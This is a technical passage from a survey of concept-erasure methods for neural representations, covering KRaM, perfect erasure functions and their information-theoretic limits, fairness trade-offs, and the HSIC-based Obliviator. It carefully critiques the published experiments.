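The lower bound follows from a standard inequality for positive semidefinite matrices, $\det(A \odot B) \ge \det(A)\prod_i B_{ii}$. Take $A = I + s\,ZZ^\top$ and B = K. Since K has ones on its diagonal, multiplying by it leaves I unchanged, so the left-hand side is the determinant in R(Z|K) and the right-hand side is the one in R(Z). (The published proof applies the inequality to $ZZ^\top$ alone and adds I afterwards, a step that doesn't hold in general, but the lemma is correct.)

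Every diagonal entry of $ZZ^\top \odot K$ is 1, so the matrix's eigenvalues sum to $n$. The determinant is largest when the eigenvalues all equal 1, which gives the upper bound.

In the example, U is about 1.17, so the mixed arrangement reaches it. The separated arrangement is at the lower bound, which R(Z|K) reaches whenever vectors from different classes are at right angles.

Lemma 1 bounds the loss but doesn't limit how much information about the concept leaks. The sign-flip arrangement from the FaRM section also reaches U, although a linear probe separates its classes without error. The same problem affects numerical concepts, because replacing any vector z by −z changes neither R(Z) nor R(Z|K), whatever the kernel. For example, a network could negate the vector of everyone over 40 without affecting its score.

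*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) restates KRaM's goal as reducing the gap U − R(Z|K) to zero while preserving R(Z). This is the same optimisation problem, since U is constant. But the gap is a poor measure of leakage. It is zero in the sign-flip example, and it stays above zero whenever a class has more members than the vectors have coordinates, even if Z is independent of C, because the members can't all be at right angles to one another.

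### Why KRaM holds the total volume constant

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that maximising R(Z|K) alone also tends to increase R(Z). They argue that the concept can then still be recovered. Two classes may each spread over a larger region but remain side by side, so a curved boundary still separates them.

Maximising R(Z|K) − R(Z) instead rewards collapse. If all four example vectors move to (1, 0), R(Z|K) is 1 and R(Z) is 0.79, a difference of 0.21. The mixed arrangement, which keeps two distinct points, gives 0.17. In the synthetic experiment, this objective made R(Z) fall substantially.

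KRaM therefore penalises any departure from the original coding rate, b = R(X):

$$\max_f\ R(Z \mid K) - \lambda\,\lvert R(Z) - b\rvert.$$

With λ = 1 and b = 1, the collapsed vectors score 0.79 and the mixed ones 1.17. The researchers first tried to enforce R(Z) = b exactly, but this hindered the growth of R(Z|K). With the penalty, R(Z) stayed close to b on the synthetic data, and R(Z|K) rose about as much as it had without a constraint.

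Further tests on the GloVe words support limiting the volume. When the researchers raised b, the target for R(Z), the vectors kept more of their neighbours, but a probe also predicted gender better. Raising λ increased this leakage too, because the network then concentrated on matching b.

In theory, the constraint works best for classes of equal size. Because the log-determinant is concave, R(Z|K) for equal classes and a given overall second-moment matrix is largest when all classes share that matrix, which is also FaRM's condition. With unequal classes, the objective's optimum can give them different matrices. Suppose d = 2, ε = 1, two-thirds of the items belong to one class, and b is such that 80% of the vectors' total squared length lies along one axis. At the optimum, about 77% of the larger class's squared length lies along that axis, compared with 86% of the smaller class's. A probe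 that squares the coordinates can use this difference to distinguish the classes.

### The alignment score and its limits

The same paper introduced the alignment score $A_k$, the average share of a vector's k nearest neighbours that it keeps after erasure. The score is k/n for random vectors. The paper mistakenly gives k/n as the minimum too, but $A_2$ is zero if five items at the corners of a regular pentagon change places so that no two old neighbours are adjacent.

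To validate the score, the researchers generated random vectors with 100 coordinates and labels that depended on them, then projected out the dominant directions one at a time. With k set to half of n, $A_k$ had a correlation of 0.994 with the accuracy of predicting the labels, compared with 0.965 for a standard nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information. On pairs of Gaussian samples whose mutual information is known exactly, the nearest-neighbour estimate had the higher correlation, at 0.989 compared with 0.969 for $A_k$.

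The first test used only linear projections. A nonlinear network can keep information while moving neighbours apart, so $A_k$ may understate what nonlinear methods preserve, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

The score also counts the loss of the concept itself as damage. For example, a dataset might be half male-biased words and half female-biased words, with the half nearest to each word being that word's own class. An eraser that thoroughly mixed the two classes would score about 0.5, the chance value, even if it preserved everything unrelated to gender.

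### Categories: little improvement over FaRM

In their main experiments, the researchers trained a ReLU network on frozen representations and probed its output with another neural network. They chose λ and the width of the Gaussian kernel by grid search. The table also includes a version of KRaM that keeps the objective but replaces the network with a linear map.

| Method | GloVe: gender accuracy | GloVe: alignment | DIAL: "race" accuracy | DIAL: sentiment accuracy |
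|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| R-LACE | 95.5% | 0.93 | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| KCE | 63.5% | 0.62 | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| FaRM | 53.9% | 0.65 | 54.2% | 74.8% |
| KRaM, linear map | 67.0% | 0.73 | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 54.0% | 72.4% |

KRaM hid both concepts far better than the linear projections, but it barely improved on FaRM. On GloVe it leaked 1.3 points less at the same alignment. On DIAL it leaked 0.2 points less but lost 2.4 more points of sentiment accuracy. These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

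The paper describes the DIAL vectors as coming from BERT, but its figures for INLP and FaRM are identical to those Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had reported for DeepMoji vectors, so DeepMoji is the more likely source.

On GloVe, the linear version leaked 19 points less than INLP, which is also linear, though it reduced the rank of the vectors to 130, compared with 210 for INLP. On DIAL, it lost almost no sentiment accuracy. But it has no guarantee against linear probes, because its objective compares second moments, not class means.

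Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues themselves conclude in their slides that KRaM can often lose a significant amount of information. Akbari and colleagues later found that it also left concepts partly predictable, and that it reduced occupation accuracy almost to chance on GPT-2 vectors of the biographies.

### Estimating mutual information directly

A more obvious objective would be to maximise I(Z;X) − I(Z;C), which rewards information about the original vector and penalises information about the concept. Neither quantity has a simple formula for learned vectors, so a network has to train on estimates of them. The researchers tried four estimators on the GloVe words. The last column is the correlation with human similarity ratings in WordSim-353.

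| Method | Gender accuracy | Alignment | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| InfoNCE | 64.0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| MINE | 76.8% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| CLUB | 98.1% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| KNIFE | 50.2% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |

KNIFE hid gender slightly better than KRaM but destroyed most of the words' similarity structure. CLUB also destroyed that structure, and it removed almost no gender information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that these methods struggle because they have to learn the estimator and the erasure function at the same time. A coding rate can be computed directly from the vectors, without an estimator.

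Three other information-based methods did no better on DIAL. MIFR kept sentiment accuracy at 75.4% but left "race" accuracy at 68.7%. CCL reduced "race" accuracy to 52.6% and sentiment accuracy to 50.7%, close to chance. ICVAE had a "race" accuracy of 53.3% and a sentiment accuracy of 66.5%, but it needs the concept label of every new item it processes.

### Numbers: when a high error misleads

*LEACE*, from the same year as KRaM, already handles numerical and vector-valued concepts for linear probes judged by squared error, although the KRaM paper states that no earlier method could erase them. LEACE's formula depends on C only through the covariance between X and C. When that covariance is zero, the best linear prediction of C is a constant, whether or not C is categorical. The KRaM experiments omit LEACE and adapt INLP, R-LACE and FaRM by dividing numerical concept values into bins.

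The researchers tested KRaM on two datasets. In the synthetic one, the concept C is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and X has 100 independent normal coordinates, each with mean C and variance C. The other dataset, UCI Crimes, describes 1,994 US communities. Its concept is the share of African-American residents, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. ΔGDP measures how far the average prediction at each value of the concept differs from the overall average.

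| Method | Synthetic: error for C | UCI: error for C | UCI: error for crime | UCI: ΔGDP | UCI: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors | 0.174 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| INLP | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.90 |
| R-LACE | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.81 |
| FaRM | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.62 |
| KRaM, linear map | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.69 |
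| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.001 | 0.59 |

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat a higher error for C as better erasure, which makes KRaM the best method on both datasets. But on the synthetic data, always guessing ½ gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. A probe with an error of 0.109 or 0.174 does worse than this constant guess, presumably because it has overfitted. Increases in error beyond 0.083 therefore reflect the probe's behavior more than the quality of the erasure.

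INLP's error of 0.084 doesn't show that it erased C either. Suppose a projection removes the direction in which all 100 coordinates are equal. The mean of the remaining vector no longer depends on C, but its variance still does. The vector's squared length divided by 99 therefore estimates C with a mean squared error of about 0.007, almost as low as the probe's error on the original vectors. Even after a projection that removes half of all directions, the same kind of estimate has an error of only about 0.013. The neural-network probe missed this signal. KRaM's normalisation removes it, though others may remain.

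KRaM's advantage is also unclear on UCI Crimes. The error for random vectors, 0.251, exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance for a number between 0 and 1, so the probe again did worse than always guessing the mean. The paper doesn't give the error of such a guess for either variable. INLP had the lowest ΔGDP, and its representations predicted crime better than KRaM's and kept many more neighbours.

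In a simpler test, the researchers drew points in the plane around (0, 2) and (0, −2) and erased the second coordinate. Afterwards, 99.998% of the variation lay along a single line, as expected if only the first coordinate survived. However, that percentage doesn't show which coordinate survived.

If the Gaussian kernel is very narrow, K becomes the identity matrix and R(Z|K) equals U whatever the network does. If it is very wide, every entry of K approaches 1 and R(Z|K) becomes R(Z). Neither extreme gives the network any information about the concept, so the probe's error on the synthetic data rose and then fell as the kernel widened.

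### Vectors: religion in online comments

To test KRaM on a concept with several scores per item, the researchers used GPT-3.5 embeddings of Jigsaw comments. They erased six religion scores at once, training on 72,000 comments that had at least one score above zero and testing on 18,000. KRaM made most of the scores harder to predict than the adapted linear methods did, with prediction error up to 76% higher than under the best of those methods. Accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. When they instead erased the eight scores for gender and sexual orientation, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.1%.

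These small losses are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If most of the comments are not toxic, a classifier could lose much of its ability to recognise toxic ones and still score above 90%.

For religion, the kernel used the cosine distance between score vectors, which ignores their length. Two comments that score 0.2 and 1 for Islam, and zero for everything else, therefore count as identical. With this kernel, the objective is to hide which religions a comment mentions, without distinguishing weak references from strong ones, but the probe had to predict the strength of each score.

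LEACE would need to remove at most six dimensions to hide the religion scores from linear regression. With larger concept vectors, its guarantee can require removing much more of the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second embedding of the input as the concept and constructs an example in which the covariance matrix between the two embeddings is invertible. The condition $P\Sigma_{XC} = 0$ then forces P to be zero, which erases the entire representation even though some of the covariances are small. KRaM has no such hard condition, so it can avoid erasing everything, but it can also leave the concept in place.

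### Images

Erasure can also stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the background colour correlates with the digit at 0.8 in the training images but not at all in the test images. Erasing the colour with KRaM raised digit accuracy on the test images from 79.9% to 87.1%.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, and the concept to erase was whether the person wore makeup. A probe's accuracy at detecting makeup fell from 85.7% to 69.6%. The demographic parity gap of the attractiveness predictions fell from 0.94 to 0.54, which is still large. If half the people wore makeup, someone who saw only the predicted attractiveness could guess who did with 63.5% accuracy.

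## Perfect erasure functions: how much information can survive

FaRM and KRaM hide gender in word vectors well but lose a lot of other information, and their results don't show how much of that loss is unavoidable. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) calculate the most information Z can keep about X while containing none about C. They also construct maps, called perfect erasure functions (PEFs), that reach this limit when the concept groups have matching distributions.

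### At most H(X|C) bits

Perfect erasure means that I(Z;C) = 0, so Z and C are independent. The paper measures utility by I(Z;X), the number of bits that Z preserves about X, and it makes these assumptions:

- The erasure function sees only X, so C affects Z only through X.
- X, Z and C each have finitely many possible values.
- The concept groups are disjoint, meaning that no representation occurs in more than one group.
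- X has more possible values than C.

The limit follows from the first assumption in two steps. Since C tells us nothing about Z once X is known, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X \mid C).$$

Under perfect erasure the first term on the right is zero, so

$$I(Z;X) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C) \le H(X \mid C).$$

Z reaches the limit exactly when Z and C together determine X. Simai and colleagues aim for this condition with their conditional autoencoder.

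Suppose there are two equally likely groups with two equally likely points each. X then holds 2 bits, one for the group and one for the point within it, and at most 1 bit can survive erasure of the group. In general, when the groups are disjoint, X determines C and the limit equals H(X) − H(C). Erasing a two-valued concept therefore need not remove more than one bit. For example, if the 15,000 gendered GloVe words are equally likely, they hold 13.87 bits, of which 12.87 could survive.

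The last assumption ensures that some information can survive, as Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) show in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*. When X has more values than C, there is a nonzero function g on the values of X that averages zero within every group, because this condition sets only one linear equation per group. An erasure function can then output 1 with probability ½ + ηg(x), for some small η, and 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 half the time in every group but still depends on X.

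### The funnel for partial erasure

Someone who accepts a little leakage can keep more. Let $\epsilon(u)$ be the smallest possible leakage I(Z;C) among all maps that keep at least u bits about X. Calmon and colleagues prove that

$$\max\{0,\ u - H(X \mid C)\} \ \le\ \epsilon(u) \ \le\ \frac{u\, I(X;C)}{H(X)}.$$

On a plot of leakage against utility, the two bounds enclose a region that the 2025 paper calls the erasure funnel. The lower bound comes from the same chain rule, because I(Z;X|C) can't exceed H(X|C). A crude strategy achieves the upper bound by releasing X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise.

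In the four-point example, keeping 1.5 bits leaks at least 0.5 bits. An eraser can achieve this by tossing a fair coin for each item and releasing either X or only the point's position within its group. A probe can recover the group for half the items and does no better than chance on the rest, which gives 75% accuracy. Releasing X three-quarters of the time and a blank otherwise also keeps 1.5 bits, but it leaks 0.75 bits and allows 87.5% accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* in one place gives the upper bound as the minimum leakage, which this example contradicts.

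Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, describe the same trade-off in terms of data compression. Rearranging the chain rule gives

$$I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) + H(X \mid Z, C) - H(X \mid C).$$

The last term is a constant, so an eraser can reduce leakage by storing fewer bits, as long as a decoder that knows C can still reconstruct X. Their method trains an encoder to save bits while the decoder receives C separately, so storing C in Z wastes bits. On census records, removing progressively more information about gender first degraded Z's information about working hours, then relationship status and occupation, and finally marital status.

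### Matching groups: a bijection onto one distribution

In the four-point example, a PEF sends one point from each group to the output $z_1$ and the other to $z_2$. Each group produces the two outputs equally often, so Z is independent of C. Anyone who knows both Z and C can recover the point, so the full 1 bit survives.

The same approach works whenever the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. In an example from the researchers' slides, three groups each have four points, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in different orders. The PEF sends the three points with probability 0.4 to one output, the three with 0.3 to another, and so on, which keeps 1.85 bits. Formally, if $P_c$ is the distribution of X in group c and Q is the common output distribution, the PEF applies a bijection $\sigma_c$ to each group such that

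$$P_c(x) = Q(\sigma_c(x)).$$

No deterministic map can reach the limit in any other case. Z and C together determine X only if the map is one-to-one within each group, so each group's output probabilities are its original probabilities in a new order. Independence then requires the output probabilities to be the same for every group.

### Unequal groups: minimum entropy coupling

If the groups don't match, the PEF chooses each output at random. It fixes a common distribution Q and gives each group a coupling, which is a joint distribution of X and Z whose marginals are $P_c$ and Q. Every group then produces outputs with distribution Q, so erasure is perfect whatever Q is. The choice matters only for utility:

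$$I(Z;X) = \sum_c p(c)\left[H(P_c) + H(Q) - H(P_c, Q)\right],$$

where $H(P_c, Q)$ is the entropy of the coupling. The best coupling for a given Q is therefore the one with the lowest entropy. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly pairs the largest remaining probabilities, comes close. Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*, prove that for two distributions its result is always within about 0.53 bits of the minimum.

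To choose Q, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try each group's own distribution and run Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a good Q in few trials. The groups' own distributions often worked better. They state that H(X|C) cannot be attained for unequal groups and leave the best Q as an open question.

The limit is out of reach for deterministic maps, but a random map can always attain it if the groups are disjoint. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, list this among the known cases where the limit is attainable. Suppose two groups are equally likely. Points a and b in the first have probability ½ each, while c and d in the second have probabilities ¾ and ¼. The limit is 0.91 bits. A deterministic map that is independent of C has to send all four points to the same output, so it keeps nothing. A PEF keeps 0.66 bits if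 Q is the first group's distribution and 0.56 if Q is the second's. But the following probabilities, with three outputs, keep the full 0.91 bits:

| Point | Output $z_1$ | Output $z_2$ | Output $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| c | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups produce the three outputs with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and the output and the group together identify the point. We can build such a table for any disjoint groups by cutting a line of length 1 for each group according to its probabilities, laying the lines on top of each other, and treating each segment between neighboring cuts as one output. This construction gives a simple answer to the open question about Q, as long as Z may take more values than any one group has.

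### Overlapping groups

The limit can be far too optimistic if the same representation occurs in several groups. Suppose X and C each have two equally likely values and agree 90% of the time. H(X|C) is then 0.47 bits. For a two-valued concept, Coban and colleagues prove that the most that can actually survive is

$$H(X) - r\,H(C),$$

where r is the total variation distance between the two groups, which is 0 for identical groups and 1 for disjoint ones. Here r is 0.8, so at most 0.2 bits can survive, and only if the eraser sees the concept label as well as X.

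In this example, an eraser that uses only X can't preserve any information about X. This follows from a condition in Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, which also covers Gaussian data. If X and C are correlated scalar Gaussian variables, any Z computed from X alone that is independent of C is also independent of X.

For finite variables, Rassouli and Gündüz show that the largest achievable I(Z;X) is the solution of a linear program. Each output z implies a probability distribution over the values of X, and independence requires all these distributions to give the same probabilities for C. The allowed distributions form a polytope, and the program weights its corners to minimize the remaining uncertainty about X. In their example, X has four values and an entropy of 1.75 bits. H(X|C) is 1.62 bits, but the largest achievable I(Z;X) is only 0.92 bits.

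*Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) notes that this program becomes hard to solve as the number of values the variables can take grows. With a two-valued concept and 15,000 representations, the polytope could have up to 112 million corners. Coban and colleagues prove that even deciding whether H(X|C) is attainable is NP-complete in general.

### Tests on synthetic points, words and comments

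Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested PEF on three-dimensional points with known distributions, so they could compute the theoretical limits. They gave each of two groups its own finite set of points and drew 10,000 samples per group. They then used neural networks to predict both the concept and the original point from Z, to estimate I(Z;C) and I(Z;X).

INLP and LEACE kept most of the information about X but leaked a lot about the concept. DCA, which directly optimises approximations of the two mutual informations, did the same. FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost much of the information about X, and a plot of the erased points showed both groups squeezed into a small region. PEF reached the limit without leakage when the groups had matching distributions. With unequal groups, it still erased the concept but fell short of the limit, and Bayesian optimisation helped slightly.

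These tests confirm the construction, but they suit PEF unusually well because it receives a finite set of points that recur many times, while the other methods are designed for continuous vectors.

On GloVe vectors, PEF leaked much less about gender than any other method. The researchers measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct X from Z. By this measure, PEF did about as well as FaRM, KRaM and DCA, losing the large advantage it had on the synthetic points. PEF's leakage also differed slightly between the two ways of choosing Q. In theory every Q gives zero leakage, so at least one of the two didn't erase gender perfectly.

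The last test used vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model, which the researchers call GPT-4 embeddings. The concept to erase was the religious group, out of six, that a Jigsaw comment referred to. PEF again leaked much less than the other methods, and its utility was similar to that of the nonlinear ones. Toxicity scores predicted from its erased vectors depended less on religion than those from any other method, and the prediction error rose only slightly. Bayesian optimisation did not help with so many dimensions.

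### What the guarantee covers in practice

PEF requires the probability of each representation in each group. For real vectors, the researchers estimated these probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each observed vector and adds the bumps. They suspect that this estimation method explains the loss of utility on GloVe. The method works poorly in high dimensions. For smooth densities in d dimensions, its mean squared error is typically proportional to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where n is the number of vectors. With 300 coordinates, halving the error would take about $2^{76}$ times as much data.

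The published algorithm is also hard to apply to new inputs. It takes a set of vectors with their concept labels and returns erased versions of the same vectors. This may be enough for word vectors, because a vocabulary is finite. But a new comment or biography will almost never have exactly the same vector as an old one, so someone would have to decide which group it belongs to and then extend the map to it. The proof doesn't cover errors in deciding the group.

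One can avoid density estimation by treating the 15,000 gendered words as the whole population, with equal probabilities. A PEF then pairs each male-biased word with a female-biased one and gives both the same vector. Z is independent of gender for a word drawn at random, but anyone who knows the label of one word in a pair can infer the other's. A training set containing a random 80% of the words includes a held-out word's partner about 80% of the time. A probe that gave the held-out word the opposite label to its partner, and guessed when the partner was missing, would be right about 90% of the time.

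Any such pairing keeps 12.87 bits, whether it matches "king" with "queen" or with an unrelated word. Relabelling the values of Z doesn't change mutual information, as Simai and colleagues point out, so mutual information can't measure whether similar words still have similar vectors. Classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches depend on that similarity. One could look for the pairing that moves the vectors least, but PEF's objective doesn't include that criterion.

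A bad pairing can even destroy all the information about a task. In the four-point example, let each group have one point with Y = 1 and one with Y = 0. If the PEF pairs points with equal task labels, Z determines Y. If it pairs points with different task labels, Z still holds 1 bit about X and none about C, but it holds no information about Y unless C is also known.

When the task is known in advance, *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) avoids this by maximising I(Z;Y) instead of I(Z;X). The maximisation is again a linear program if the variables take finitely many values and the size of Z is unlimited.

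### The limit on accuracy when task and concept correlate

Losing one bit out of almost fourteen sounds harmless, but the task may depend on that bit. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit on accuracy when Y and C both have two values. If a prediction $\hat{Y}$ is independent of C, its error rates in the two groups satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}_0 + \mathrm{err}_1 \ \ge\ \left|P(Y=1 \mid C=0) - P(Y=1 \mid C=1)\right|.$$

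The right-hand side is the difference between the groups' base rates (how often Y is 1 in each group). The limit applies to every prediction made from a perfectly erased Z, because anything computed from Z is also independent of C.

To prove this, let $q$ be the share of each group for which the classifier predicts 1. This share is the same in both groups because $\hat{Y}$ is independent of $C$. In a group with base rate $b_c$, the classifier gets at least a fraction $|q - b_c|$ wrong because it predicts 1 too often or too rarely. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least $|b_0 - b_1|$.

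With base rates of 80% and 20%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 60%. If the groups are equally large, the average error is at least 30%, so accuracy can't exceed 70%. The most skewed version of the DIAL tweets has these base rates if happy and sad tweets are equally common, so sentiment accuracy after perfect erasure can't exceed 70% on tweets with the same skew.

When group sizes are unequal, overall accuracy can be high even if a classifier gets most of the smaller group wrong. If one group makes up 90% of the data, a classifier that makes no errors on that group and gets 60% of the other group wrong has an overall accuracy of 94%.

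If some dependence remains, the limit is looser, and the groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts 1. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on census data by predicting whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a network against an adversary that predicted gender, and varied the adversary's weight in the loss.

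| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Reducing the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A weight of 50 lowered accuracy much more, with almost no further reduction in the gap. The theorem doesn't explain these losses, because even for predictions fully independent of gender, it only requires the group errors to add up to at least 0.197, and they already added up to 0.275 without an adversary.

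The 70% limit holds for data with the same skew but need not hold on a balanced test set, where Y and C are unrelated. A classifier can reach the limit on the skewed data by making no errors in the group with the 80% base rate and, in the other group, predicting 1 for every item with Y = 1 and three-quarters of the items with Y = 0. It then predicts 1 for 80% of each group, so its predictions are independent of C. On balanced data its accuracy rises to 81%, but its predictions now depend on C, because it predicts 1 for 50% of the first group and 87.5% of the second. If an eraser instead makes Z independent of C on balanced data, the theorem sets no limit on accuracy there, because the base-rate gap is zero.

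## Obliviator: driving a kernel measure of dependence to zero

The best possible score on FaRM's or KRaM's loss doesn't imply erasure, and perfect erasure functions need probabilities that are hard to estimate for real vectors. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a network to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z and C are independent, and it can be estimated directly from a sample.

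### HSIC as covariance between functions

In the four-cluster example, neither coordinate covaries with the class, but their product does. HSIC extends this idea by measuring covariance between functions of the two variables. Take a function f of Z from one RKHS and a function g of C from another, both with norm 1, and choose the pair with the largest covariance:

$$\max_{f,\,g}\ \mathrm{Cov}\left(f(Z),\ g(C)\right).$$

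Akbari and colleagues call f and g witness functions. Their norms must be limited because otherwise a function with a sharp spike at every data point could covary with the labels in any sample, even if Z and C were independent.

The best pair comes from the singular value decomposition that kSAL also uses, applied to the covariance between the kernel features of the two variables. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the covariance of the best pair, and the smaller ones belong to further pairs. HSIC adds up their squares:

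$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C) = \sum_j \sigma_j^2.$$

Estimating this sum doesn't require the decomposition. If $K_Z$ and $K_C$ are the Gram matrices of n examples and their labels, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Z, C) = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(K_Z J K_C J), \qquad J = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where J subtracts the mean from each set of features. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) proposed the criterion and showed that the estimate approaches the population value as the sample grows.

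For the four clusters, let $K_C$ be 1 for two items with the same label and 0 otherwise. Centring changes these values to ½ and −½. With the linear kernel, $K_Z$ is 2 for a point and itself, −2 for a point and its opposite, and 0 for points in different classes. The entries within each class cancel, so HSIC is 0. With the kernel $(z^\top z')^2$, all eight entries within the classes are 4 and the rest are 0. The trace is 8 × 4 × ½ = 16, so HSIC is 16/16 = 1. The witness function for Z is $\sqrt{2}\,z_1z_2$, which is proportional to the product that determines the class.

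With two equally common classes and this label kernel, HSIC is one eighth of the squared distance between the classes' average feature vectors. An HSIC of zero is therefore LEACE's equal-means condition, applied to the kernel features of Z. With the linear kernel, it means that the classes have the same mean. With $(z^\top z')^2$, it means that they have the same second moments, the condition behind FaRM's loss. With a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, it means that they have the same distribution, so Z is independent of C. For the four clusters, the Gaussian kernel gives

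$$\frac{(1 - e^{-4\gamma})^2}{8},$$

which is above zero for every positive γ.

### A second feature map, applied to the output

KCE and kSAL protect only against probes that are linear in the features left after erasure. Obliviator instead computes HSIC on the final output Z, so its measure also accounts for probes that apply another nonlinear function to Z.

For example, removing the class direction from the Gaussian features of the four clusters left a rotated square whose classes a nonlinear probe could still separate. For that square, HSIC with the kernel $(z^\top z')^2$ is $(1 - e^{-8\gamma})^2/16$, so Obliviator's loss would penalise it.

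Sadeghi and colleagues avoided this second transformation to keep a closed-form solution. Akbari and colleagues include it and solve the resulting harder problem numerically. Their method doesn't have to train an adversary, because the trace formula already accounts for all the witness functions in the chosen RKHS.

### The two steps of each round

Obliviator works in rounds. In round t, an encoder, which is a small neural network, turns the current input $X^{(t)}$ into an output $Z^{(t)}$. In the first round, the input is the original representation X. The encoder minimises

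$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z^{(t)}, C) - \tau_X\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z^{(t)}, X) - \tau_t\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z^{(t)}, X^{(t)}) - \tau_Y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z^{(t)}, Y).$$

The first term reduces dependence on the concept. The others reward dependence on the original representation, on the current input and, in supervised erasure only, on the task label.

Minimizing a simplified version of this loss finds the linear edit that LEACE missed. For the four clusters, the simplified loss keeps only the terms for C and X, with the kernel $z^\top z' + (z^\top z')^2$ on the output and a linear kernel on X. Leaving the points unchanged gives a loss of $1 - 2\tau_X$. Sending each point to $(\sqrt{2}\,x_1, 0)$ preserves the vectors' lengths, makes the two classes identical, and lowers the loss to $-2\tau_X$.

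Akbari and colleagues include the terms for X and $X^{(t)}$ even when Y is available because HSIC is a single sum over many kinds of dependence, so training can weaken the smaller ones while the total stays high. A feature that matters only slightly for predicting Y may account for much more of the variation in X, so the term for X can help preserve it. On the biographies, they set $\tau_Y$ to 4, $\tau_X$ to 0.02 and $\tau_t$ to 0.05.

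The second step reshapes the output. It looks for functions of $Z^{(t)}$ that covary strongly with functions of $X^{(t)}$, X and Y but have no covariance with any function of C. Write $\hat\Sigma_{AZ}$ for the estimated covariance matrix between the kernel features of a variable A and those of $Z^{(t)}$. Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for the directions that $\hat\Sigma_{CZ}$ sends to zero. The functions come from the eigenvalue problem

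$$Q^\top\left(\hat\Sigma_{X^{(t)}Z}^\top\hat\Sigma_{X^{(t)}Z} + \tau'_X\,\hat\Sigma_{XZ}^\top\hat\Sigma_{XZ} + \tau'_Y\,\hat\Sigma_{YZ}^\top\hat\Sigma_{YZ}\right)Q\,v = \lambda v,$$

where $\tau'_X$ and $\tau'_Y$ are a separate pair of weights. Obliviator keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a small fraction of the largest one, 0.0001 for the biographies. The values of the corresponding functions become the next input, $X^{(t+1)}$.

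Restricting the search to Q is linear erasure in a feature space, much as in kSAL. For a binary concept, it removes one direction. Nonlinear dependence can remain in the new coordinates, and the next encoder is trained to reduce it.

Obliviator can sharply reduce the number of coordinates. At one stage on fine-tuned BERT vectors of the biographies, only three were left, from which probes predicted occupation with about 85% accuracy and gender with about 60%. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that erased vectors with a different dimension can't be put back into the network that produced the originals.

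### Why one encoder was not enough

Akbari and colleagues expected that training a single encoder on these competing aims would produce a poor solution. They instead use repeated rounds, which allow smaller changes, and the eigenvalue step makes useful information more prominent so that the next encoder is less likely to remove it.

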